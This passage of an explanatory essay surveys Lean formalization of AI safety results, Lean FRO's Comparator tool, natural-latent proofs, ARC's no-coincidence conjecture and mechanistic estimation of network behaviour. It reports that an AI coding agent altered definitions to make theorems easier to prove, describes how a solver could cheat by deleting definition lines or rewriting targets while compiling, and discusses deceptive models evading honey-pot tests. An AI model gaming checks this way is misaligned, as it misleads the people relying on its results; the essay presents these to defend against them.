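The definition lists four properties of Q. Its values are not negative, they add up to 1, and none exceeds γ(a)/q. The fourth property, `best`, replaces the sorting. It requires that if an action gets any probability, every action with a higher score gets its full share. The definition differs slightly from the article because it lets actions with equal scores split their share in any way, but the cost bound holds however they split it.

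The sanity check is meant to catch mistakes in the definition. Suppose the `cap` line had `γ a * q` instead of `γ a / q`. The values of Q would then add up to at most q, so for any q below 1 nothing would be a quantilizer. The cost bound would still be provable, because nothing would satisfy its hypothesis. But the sanity check would be false, and a prover that tried it would fail or find a disproof.

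### How Comparator compares the two files

An AI system gets the target file and returns a solution. It could cheat by editing the definition. For example, if it deleted the `total` line, it could "prove" that a quantilizer always exists by setting every Q(a) to zero, and the altered file would compile without a `sorry`.

Lean FRO's *Comparator* prevents this. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, first built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator then builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated area from which code cannot change the rest of the computer. It checks that every definition the theorem statements depend on is the same in both files, that the proofs use only the allowed axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proofs. It would reject the solution that omits the `total` line because the two files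 define `IsQuantilizer` differently.

These guarantees hold only if the target file comes from someone trustworthy, the kernel and the sandbox work correctly, and the user has not already compiled the solution on the same machine. While compiling, a malicious solution could rewrite the target into something easier to prove.

Target files can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and the Manifund proposal allows this where other statements determine the meaning well enough. Comparator then checks the definition's name and type, but not whether it is the definition the author wanted. If the quantilizer file had left Q open and required only the cost bound, a solver could have answered with the base distribution, which satisfies the bound but ignores the score. Lean FRO therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a target leaves a definition open.

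By December 2025, hardly anyone seems to have used Comparator. Rute (2025) asked Lean users whether they had, in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, and a mathematician who had worked on Erdős problems with AI and a member of the Seed-Prover team both replied that they had not. Rute thought the rule about compiling guarded against attacks that AI systems of the time could not carry out, and recommended the tool even to people who did not follow the rule. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* now uses Comparator to check solutions automatically.

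### What the quantilizer theorem takes for granted

A verified proof of `cost_bound` would not justify the assumptions that the base distribution is safe and that the cost function measures the harm people care about.

The file does not assume that the base cost is small, so the figure of 0.001 needs a separate justification. If the base distribution imitates people who do harm fairly often, its expected cost might be 0.2 on a scale where the worst outcome is 1. With q = 0.01, the bound is then 20, which is uninformative because the cost can never exceed 1.

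The theorem holds for every non-negative cost function `c`, so nobody has to write down the right one. But someone still has to believe that the base distribution has a low expected cost when `c` measures actual harm. The cost of an action must also stay the same when the AI system takes it. For example, one trader selling some shares is harmless, but thousands of copies of an AI system selling at the same moment could start a crash.

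The theorem also covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a given sequence of ten actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by treating a whole plan as one action, but then needs a trusted distribution over plans.

Jessica Taylor's paper contains a stronger argument for quantilizers. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the important result is the optimality theorem, which says that if you know only that the base distribution has a bounded expected cost, you cannot do better than to quantilize. The comment also gives a simpler method that is almost as good, sampling N actions from the base distribution and choosing the best. The guarantee is similar because an action can be chosen only if it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability.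 Training a quantilizer is harder, and an author who favours risk-averse AI systems called it an open problem in a reply to a reader of the newsletter published by Forethought, a research organisation.

### Why people write the statements

In the proposal, the applicant writes that using Lean somewhere in a pipeline does not by itself prevent low-quality work. The applicant expects AI systems to become very good at proofs but is less sure that people will be able to trust them to state a problem faithfully. The applicant had already seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove.

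Writing statements by hand is worthwhile when they are short and their proofs are long. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* gives a good example in a theorem about the cohomology of sheaves, which a standard geometry textbook states in one sentence. A person fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, and AI agents wrote the code. The code came to 5,061 lines, took 35 days, and cost about $15,000 in computing.

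The quantilizer is at the other extreme. Its definition and theorem take up about ten lines, and the proof of the cost bound would take about five. Trusting the kernel instead of reading that proof would save even a careful reader little time. Much of alignment theory may be like this, with the effort going into the definitions rather than the proofs.

People could also let AI write the statements and then check the translation. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) does this for research papers in economics and computation. A language model writes all the Lean, and people, with help from a model, compare the formal statements with the paper's claims. This saves typing and lets the library grow faster, but it relies on readers noticing errors in text they didn't write. The Manifund applicant suggested testing how well people spot deliberately corrupted statements, which would help to decide between the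 two approaches.

The applicant conceded that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and expected the main benefits to be practice and infrastructure for when AI systems are more capable and less trustworthy. One possible use was a bounty scheme that pays for submitted proofs if Comparator accepts them.

The budget ranged from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six months. On 28 July 2026 the project had no bids, and the planned collection does not seem to have appeared.

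Donors have paid for related work. Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* describes a project that received $17,800 from one funder and $1,920 from another. The project runs from August to November 2026 and uses AI systems to produce theorems about the inner workings of language models, with Lean checking the proofs. Its pilot question is how many attention heads (components of these models) are needed to represent a given true-or-false function. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million for semi-automated alignment research and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution said in its launch post that it planned to begin with informal mathematics and experiments.

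### A broken proof that AI replaced

A result in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows how the proposed division of labour can work. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden quantities, called latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are functions of the other's. This matters for alignment because an AI system might predict the world well using concepts that don't correspond to human ones.

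*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Once you know the bias, one batch of rolls gives no further information about the other, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. A latent with these two properties is natural. It is deterministic if it is a function of the data, and stochastic if it can involve further randomness. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good.

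In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), after working on it for most of four months. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell could not repair. A year later Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a new proof in Lean after about a month of work with AI models. For two observed variables X and Y and any latent V, the theorem provides a function Γ of the data with

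I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]

On the left, the first term is the information that X and Y still share once Γ is known, and the other two are the uncertainty about Γ that remains after seeing only X or only Y. These three errors are zero for a perfect natural latent. The right-hand side measures the same kinds of error for V. The constant C is the same for every distribution, and the proof gave C = 1771.

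Lorell did not write the proof out in prose and had not closely studied how it worked. A commenter under the post had independently written a Lean statement of the same conjecture before the announcement, without using AI. A short piece of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that statement, and the commenter ran the result through Comparator. "This way I do not need to trust any AI output at all", the commenter wrote. The Manifund proposal describes almost exactly this procedure.

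With help from AI models, other people then lowered the constant C to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally to below 7, which is better than the 9 claimed in the broken proof. A separate computer calculation showed that C must be greater than 2.

The discussion also includes a kind of mistake that Comparator cannot catch. One contributor produced a Lean proof for any number of observed variables, read the statements and was happy with them, but later noticed that the theorem used the wrong condition. It should have required that each variable alone reveals the latent, but the proof assumed only that all the variables except one reveal it together. The two conditions are identical when there are two variables, so the mistake is easy to miss. A corrected version followed.

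Someone who had used many AI tokens on the problem said that it wasn't particularly important to Wentworth's wider research programme. The problem probably attracted so much effort because anyone could see what would count as a solution.

### Zarncke's Lean model of alignment

Formal versions of safety results predate these projects. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of a theorem about debate between AI systems and called the theorem fairly simple. In August 2026 Gunnar Zarncke published a much more ambitious formalization, a Lean model of the open problems of alignment and how they depend on one another. Zarncke tried to reduce each problem to a true-or-false proposition, called a bridge. The AI model Fable helped write the Lean code, including the statements.

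The code on debate models a claim as a formula built from basic facts with "and", "or" and "not". The theorem `debate_tracks_truth` shows that the debate reaches the right verdict if the judge is right about every basic fact. Another theorem, `erring_judge_flips_debate`, gives a case in which the judge is wrong about a fact and the debate certifies a false claim.

A commenter read the code and objected that these theorems were trivial. A judge who knows whether the door is locked and whether the alarm is on can work out "the door is locked and the alarm is on" without any debaters. The theorem about judge error covers one chosen example, in which the judge and the verdict are both wrong. The commenter found that a third theorem, `debate_truth_separated_from_judge_correction_step`, amounted to simple inequalities between integers, with variable names taken from debate.

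The commenter was also suspicious of how often the code used the keyword `axiom`. This is the bridge for corrigibility, which concerns whether people can keep correcting a system:

```lean
axiom MB4_correction_legitimacy :
  ∀ A : System, CorrectionIntegrity A → PreservesCorrectionOperator A
```

The model assumes that if a system's correction channel has integrity, then the system preserves the process by which people correct it. This assumption is a large part of what one would want to prove about corrigibility.

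Zarncke conceded most of this. The debate theorem does amount to evaluating a formula, and a judge who can score every basic fact doesn't need a debate. Zarncke also agreed that the judge-error example should not have appeared as a general theorem about certification, and that the third theorem's name was misleading because the theorem was not about the debate game.

In defence, Zarncke argued that one example is enough to refute the claim that debate certifies truth whatever the judge does. The files on the debate game contain no axioms, and the code treats the main theorem from Irving's research as an imported result and does not claim to reprove it. Zarncke also pointed to more complete work elsewhere in the code on shutting systems down and getting them to report what they know. The bridges are axioms because they are hypotheses for other researchers to examine, and Zarncke asked how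 to package them better. On 22 August, after feedback from several people, Zarncke published a revised overview.

The defence of the axioms is reasonable, since Zarncke described them as hypotheses and published the commands that list the axioms behind a theorem. It would be safer, though, for each theorem to list the bridges it needs among its assumptions, so that a reader would see them in the statement. Axioms can also contradict one another, in which case every theorem follows from them, and the kernel does not check for this. An example that satisfies all the bridges at once would rule out a contradiction among them.

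The complaint about triviality is harder to answer, and it partly applies to the quantilizer. With its variables renamed, `cost_bound` is also just a simple inequality about sums. But its main assumption describes a system a designer could try to build, one that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as a known distribution does. `debate_tracks_truth`, by contrast, assumes a judge who is right about every basic fact, and anyone with such a judge could skip the debate.

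## The Alignment Research Center's conjecture that surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

Zarncke's debate theorems were easy to prove because they assumed so much. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has a short conjecture about circuits that assumes very little. ARC suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture, even if it is true.

The conjecture comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians believe some statements they can't prove. Most believe, for example, that all ten digits appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3s made up 11% of the digits, and nobody can see any reason why they would. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

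The reason does not have to be a proof. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians had a good informal explanation for this pattern, but their only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

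ARC cares about the principle because trained neural networks behave in surprising ways. GPT-4, for example, predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights does. ARC wants to explain such facts from the weights, in a form that a program can use even if no person can follow it. It would then use the explanations to estimate, for instance, how often a network will do something catastrophic. The plan fails if no such explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes two big bets. The first, and the only one the conjecture concerns, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that people can find them for neural networks with reasonable resources, which he puts at less than even odds.

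### The statement

A Boolean circuit is a set of connected gates that turns one string of bits into another. In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the output always determines the input. A NOT gate, which flips a bit, is reversible, but an AND gate isn't, because three different inputs give 0.

Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. An input is a hit if both it and its output end in n zeros. P(C) is the property that C has no hits.

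**Computational no-coincidence conjecture.** There is a program V, the verifier, that takes a reversible circuit C and a string of bits π, the advice string, and runs in polynomial time. It meets two conditions:

1. For every C with property P(C), there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such advice string.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square or cube.

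The simplest circuit without hits flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The advice string could state that each wire passes through exactly one NOT gate, and V could confirm this by checking the circuit.

The advice string resembles a certificate, but V can accept a circuit that has hits, as long as it does this for only a small fraction of random circuits. So an accepted advice string is only evidence that the circuit may have no hits.

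The Alignment Research Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Every gate takes three wires, chosen at random, and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* showed that the choice of gates matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates leaves the all-zeros input unchanged, and that input is always a hit. If random circuits used only these gates, the conjecture would be trivially true, because V could run each circuit once on all zeros and reject it if the output is also all zeros.

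### How unlikely it is to have no hits

Take n = 10. The circuit has 30 wires and 1,000 gates, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of its inputs end in ten zeros. Suppose that it scrambles its inputs as thoroughly as a random permutation would. Each of those inputs then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so the circuit should have about 1,024 hits. The chance that it has none is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

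which is a decimal point followed by 444 zeros before the first other digit. In general the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Real circuits lack hits more often than this, since at every size there is a circuit that flips every bit, which has none. The calculation is about circuits without special structure. If they practically never lack hits, a circuit that does lack them probably has some structure that explains why. The conjecture is that a short advice string can always describe that structure.

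This argument works only if the chance that a random circuit has no hits, multiplied by the number of circuits, is small. At n = 10 it isn't. There are about 10^6,400 ways to build a random circuit of that size, so a vast number of them would have no hits by accident. At n = 20 there are about 10^56,000 circuits, but the chance has fallen to about 10^(−455,000), so we should expect no such accidents. Small sizes are not a problem for the conjecture, because for any fixed n the verifier can try every input.

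### Earlier versions

ARC first tried the idea on graphs, as one of its researchers explains in the same discussion. Each graph has three groups of n points, and a line joins each pair of points from different groups with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, that probability is 0.01, and the graph has about three million lines and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. Well over ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. V had to run in time proportional to the number of lines, because with more time it could count the triangles directly.

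This version is true, but for an uninteresting reason. A graph can have that many extra triangles only if it has too many lines or if the lines cluster between certain points far more than expected by chance. The advice string can show where they cluster, and V can check this quickly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are sums of products of a table's entries and are very hard to compute exactly. ARC decided that these settings were too simple and moved on to circuits.

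Its first circuit version used ordinary circuits with n input bits and a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This had two problems:

- Random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions. If they have many layers, most of them give the same output for every input, so a constant output is no surprise.
- V doesn't need any advice. It can run the circuit on a hundred inputs and accept if it gets 1 every time. A circuit that behaved like a random function would pass with probability 2^(−100).

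The next version had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a random input gives all zeros with probability only 2^(−n). With n = 100, V would need about 10³⁰ samples on average to find such an input. Random circuits could still be nearly constant, but reversible circuits solve this problem too, since they give different outputs for different inputs.

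ARC isn't committed to the present wording and would revise it again if someone found a clever way for V to succeed by sampling.

### The link to NP = coNP

A hit is easy to check by running the circuit on it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The question "Does C have no hits?" is in coNP, because a single hit certifies a "no". It is much less clear how to certify a "yes" without trying all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros.

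If NP and coNP were the same class, every "yes" would also have a short certificate, and V could be right about every circuit. If V could never accept a circuit with a hit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists and ARC think the classes differ. ARC's conjecture is much weaker than NP = coNP because it allows V to be wrong about a small share of random circuits.

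This equivalence requires the question about hits to be as hard as any question in coNP. A footnote in ARC's post sketches the proof. Start with any circuit D that turns n bits into one bit, and build a new circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, called x, y and z:

- If D(x) = 1, C′ leaves everything unchanged.
- If D(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z.

C′ is reversible because x comes out unchanged, so one can compute D(x) again and undo the flip. When z is all zeros and D(x) = 1, the output still ends in zeros, so the input is a hit. If D(x) = 0 instead, the output ends in ones and the input isn't a hit. C′ therefore has a hit exactly when some x makes D output 1, in which case D is called satisfiable. So P(C′) is true exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

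The footnote has "satisfiable" instead, which is a slip. Suppose D outputs 0 for every x. Then C′ always flips z and never has a hit, so P(C′) is true although D is unsatisfiable. The slip doesn't affect the conjecture. Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest problems in coNP, so the corrected footnote shows that deciding P is hard for coNP, which is what ARC needs. As printed, the footnote would show that it is hard for NP.

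This is the sort of mistake that Lean catches. The corrected claim could look like this:

```lean
abbrev Bits (n : ℕ) := Fin n → Bool
abbrev State (n : ℕ) := Bits n × Bits n × Bits n

def build {n : ℕ} (D : Bits n → Bool) : State n → State n :=
  fun (x, y, z) => if D x then (x, y, z) else (x, y, fun i => !(z i))

def NoHit {n : ℕ} (F : State n → State n) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, (F (x, y, fun _ => false)).2.2 ≠ fun _ => false

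theorem noHit_iff {n : ℕ} (hn : 0 < n) (D : Bits n → Bool) :
    NoHit (build D) ↔ ∀ x, D x = false := by
  sorry
```

The footnote's version would end in `∃ x, D x = true`, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. The theorem is also unprovable without the assumption `hn`, because when n = 0 the block z is empty and flipping it changes nothing.

A complete formalization would also expose a gap. ARC defines a reversible circuit as one in which every gate is reversible, but the footnote shows only that C′ as a whole is reversible. The argument still needs a construction of C′ from small reversible gates. *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) proves that a closely related problem is among the hardest in coNP, using circuits made only of Toffoli and NOT gates, and its proof uses "unsatisfiable" correctly.

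### What "99%" refers to

A reader who posts as glauberdebona asked which circuits the 99% covers. As written, condition 2 applies to all random circuits, including those without hits. V must accept those, so if they made up more than 1% of random circuits, no V could meet both conditions. Perhaps ARC meant 99% of the circuits that do have hits.

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replied that the two readings are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have no hits. If that were false, he thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, because having no hits would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. He was happy with either version but found the narrower one a bit more natural.

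The fraction does seem to be tiny. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a theorem by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent, so circuits without hits are rare.

The number 99 has no special meaning. Neyman called it a "kind-of lazy" way to make a bold claim without working out how V's errors depend on the size of the circuit. He suspects that V could be right about all but an exponentially small share of random circuits.

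But V needs some room for error. Consider a circuit with n = 10 that leaves the first ten bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other twenty. Only 1,024 settings of those twenty bits end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a hit. About 37% of such circuits have no hits, and they may look just like the other 63%. V can accept every circuit of this kind because its first ten bits are unchanged, which almost never happens in a random circuit. A verifier allowed no mistakes would have to tell the circuits with hits from those without.

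### A version for neural networks

Random circuits differ greatly from trained networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture for networks with random weights. They first asked when such networks behave like random functions. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the function each neuron applies, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a common activation function, meets both conditions. ReLU, another common one, meets them only if one subtracts a constant from it.

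Their conjecture is about tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The rest, including the 99% figure, is the same as in ARC's version.

The statement seems to contain a miscount. A given input produces n negative numbers with probability 2^(−n), and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one input does this. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input, which is too common to be an outrageous coincidence. V must accept all of those networks, so it can't reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2) and the chance of having none would again be minute.

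Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They think a proof of ARC's version would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpreting networks feasible. If ARC's version is false, they expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models.

### Making the conjecture stronger

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), glauberdebona showed that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which V's error rate on circuits with hits is as small as one likes. The argument uses V to check its own mistakes:

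1. Call C a mistake if it has a hit and some advice string makes V accept it. Mistakes are easy to certify, since one can show the hit and the advice string.
2. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is as hard as any problem in NP. So there is a quick translation f that turns any circuit C into another circuit f(C), which has a hit exactly when C is a mistake.
3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice string.
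4. If C has no hits, it isn't a mistake, so f(C) has no hits either and V can accept both. The new verifier therefore still meets condition 1.
5. If C is a mistake, f(C) has a hit, and V may reject it.

The extra assumption is that each round catches at least some fixed share δ of the remaining mistakes. After m rounds the error rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to get from 1% to one in a million.

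If f squares the size of a circuit, three rounds raise the size to the 8th power and 88 rounds raise it to the power 2⁸⁸. That is still polynomial by the definition, but nobody could run a circuit that large.

The assumption could also fail. A mistake is a circuit that has a hit but shares some suspicious structure with circuits that have no hit, and f might preserve that structure, so that V is fooled again every time. The author thinks translating through an unrelated problem would probably remove the structure. Hilton said the stronger conjecture seemed plausible, but he didn't see why the assumption should be true.

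Neyman pointed out a limit to this approach. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so once the error rate ε is low enough, V makes no mistakes. If V's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), V could reach that point in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The author had suggested that a stronger assumption might give such a running time, provided the translations also remained efficient. Neyman thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show this equivalence.

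### Why there may never be a proof

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so nobody could prove or disprove it from those axioms. A proof of condition 1 would have to rule out that some circuit without any structure, at some enormous size, has no hits by pure luck. This is overwhelmingly unlikely, but showing that it is unlikely doesn't prove that it never happens.

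The conjecture is precise enough to write in Lean, but there may be no proof for the kernel to accept, which makes it an awkward target for machine checking. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that probably works. Researchers could then test it by building circuits without hits, disguising their structure, and asking an AI system to find advice that V accepts. They could also draw random circuits and try to trick V into accepting them. Tricks that worked on far more than 1% of a large sample would be strong evidence against V, but if they failed, better ones might still exist. Condition 2 might be provable for a particular V, as it was for triangles, but support for condition 1 would have to come from the tests.

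One commenter argued that nobody could disprove the conjecture by exhibiting a counterexample. The counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, together with a proof that none of them has a hit. But V could be a program that accepts such proofs as advice, and then the proof would be short advice for every circuit in the family. Neyman replied that this rules out only explicit counterexamples, and that someone could still show that every V fails on some circuit without saying which one.

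Any disproof would also show that NP and coNP differ, since V could be perfect if they were the same. That would imply P ≠ NP (P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time) and so settle the most famous open question in computer science. This used to be a good reason to expect no disproof soon, but it is a weaker one now that long-standing conjectures in complexity theory are being resolved. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* announced two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, which concerns an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question.

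### The evidence so far

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and glauberdebona leans towards that view. A sceptic in the comments argued that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true". For example, some simple programs halt after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason.

Hilton answered that the principle doesn't cover ordinary accidents. Ten bits are enough to pick out one program from about a thousand. If each program has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will, and nobody needs to explain those ten. The principle applies only when a coincidence is so unlikely that we shouldn't expect it in any of the programs. The sceptic replied that any system of informal arguments, like any system of proofs, will have blind spots, and that these will look like coincidences. They disagree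 about whether such blind spots can produce a circuit without hits, and neither side has an example.

When ARC's researchers randomly sampled small reversible circuits that had no hits, the reason was obvious from looking at the circuit. This is weak evidence about large circuits. With n = 3, even a random permutation has no hits about once in 9,600 tries, so a small circuit can have no hits by chance, whereas the conjecture is about circuits large enough that this shouldn't happen.

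As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a proof or disproof of the conjecture, or an attempt at either by an AI system. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for some time. Its research now centres on the matching sampling principle, a related conjecture about estimating a program's average output (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a stronger form of that principle by finding a counterexample.

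## Estimating what a neural network does without running it

The usual way to estimate a neural network's average behaviour is sampling: running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works well for common behaviour but often misses rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, just as they would with a harmless model.

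Capable systems are harder to test because they may recognize a test. For example, ARC would like to know whether a system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testers can set up "honey pots", which are situations meant to tempt the system, but a highly intelligent system may not fall for them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how the weights could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough for a rough estimate of the three probabilities, but it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe. With programs that exploit structure like this, a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability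 of a catastrophe without ever seeing one.

### The matching sampling principle

Let f(W, x) be the output of a network with weights W on a random input x. If someone estimates the mean output by averaging N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a program can do at least as well by analyzing the weights.

**Matching sampling principle, average case.** For every network architecture there is an estimator G that takes the weights W and a tolerance ε, and meets three conditions:

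1. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random weights, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without this third condition, the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two. A Lean version would therefore need a definition that nobody has yet written.

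The working rule, as Winer explains it, is never to assume that inputs you haven't tried behave like inputs you have. Winer's example uses the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1.

- A sampler assumes that the other numbers are similar and answers (530 − 470)/1,000 = 0.06.
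- A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score tells you nothing about another's. The numbers it has checked therefore count only for themselves, and it answers 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006.

The mechanistic answer is much closer here. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total of the scores up to N grows barely faster than √N, as it would with coin tosses, so the average is probably around 0.00003 in size. But the method depends on its starting assumptions, and its estimates could be very inaccurate if those were wrong. To address this, ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, which implies that such a failure would have a reason, and someone could give the estimator that reason as advice.

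The rule would be useful against a deceptive model. If a model behaves well on 100 tests, the estimate from sampling is that it nearly always behaves well. A mechanistic estimator doesn't extend those results to other inputs until it finds an explanation for the good behaviour in the weights.

Trained networks need a stronger principle, because training selects unusual weights. ARC's full version covers every choice of weights, and the estimator receives an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. In a first draft, the explanation could just be the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version adds that a program can find the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training.

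### Cumulant propagation

The best-developed case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights, then applies an activation function to each result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

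The method carries a description of the numbers from layer to layer, in the form of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and third-order ones measure lopsidedness. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

A small example shows the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

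1. A neuron in the first layer receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. This is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
2. ReLU sets the negative half to zero. The output a₁ has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326.
3. Another neuron receives 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Its output a₂ has the same cumulants and is independent of a₁.
4. A neuron in the second layer receives a₁ − 0.5a₂. Its mean is μ = 0.399 − 0.199 ≈ 0.199 and its variance is σ² = 0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 ≈ 0.426.
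5. To get past the next ReLU, treat this sum as normal. The average output is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) ≈ 0.372, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value.

The true average is 0.323. Step 5 is inaccurate because the distribution of a₁ − 0.5a₂ is skewed, with a third cumulant κ₃ of 0.286. Including this cumulant subtracts κ₃μφ(μ/σ)/(6σ³) ≈ 0.013, which lowers the estimate to 0.359 and removes about a quarter of the error.

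The remaining error is large because the neuron adds only two terms. A neuron in a wide layer adds hundreds, and their sum is usually much closer to a normal distribution, so a few orders of cumulants describe it well. Depth increases the error, because the estimate for each layer introduces a small error that carries into the next.

The full algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. The cumulants can be updated exactly when the weights are applied, but only approximately when ReLU is applied. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls the exact steps "deduction" and the simplifying steps "projection". Projection keeps the description from growing exponentially, but at width 256 there are still about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues store the cumulants in a compressed form that makes the algorithm faster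 by a factor of about n.

Wu and colleagues also had to treat some cumulants separately. The covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks as the network gets wider, so a short series approximates its effect well. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, and the same series leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. When they removed their corrections for this, the total error stopped falling with width.

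They proved that the method with the corrections needs only about 1/n of the time that sampling needs to reach the same error. The theorem applies to wide networks with a fixed number of layers when the target error is small enough. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though they expect it can be extended.

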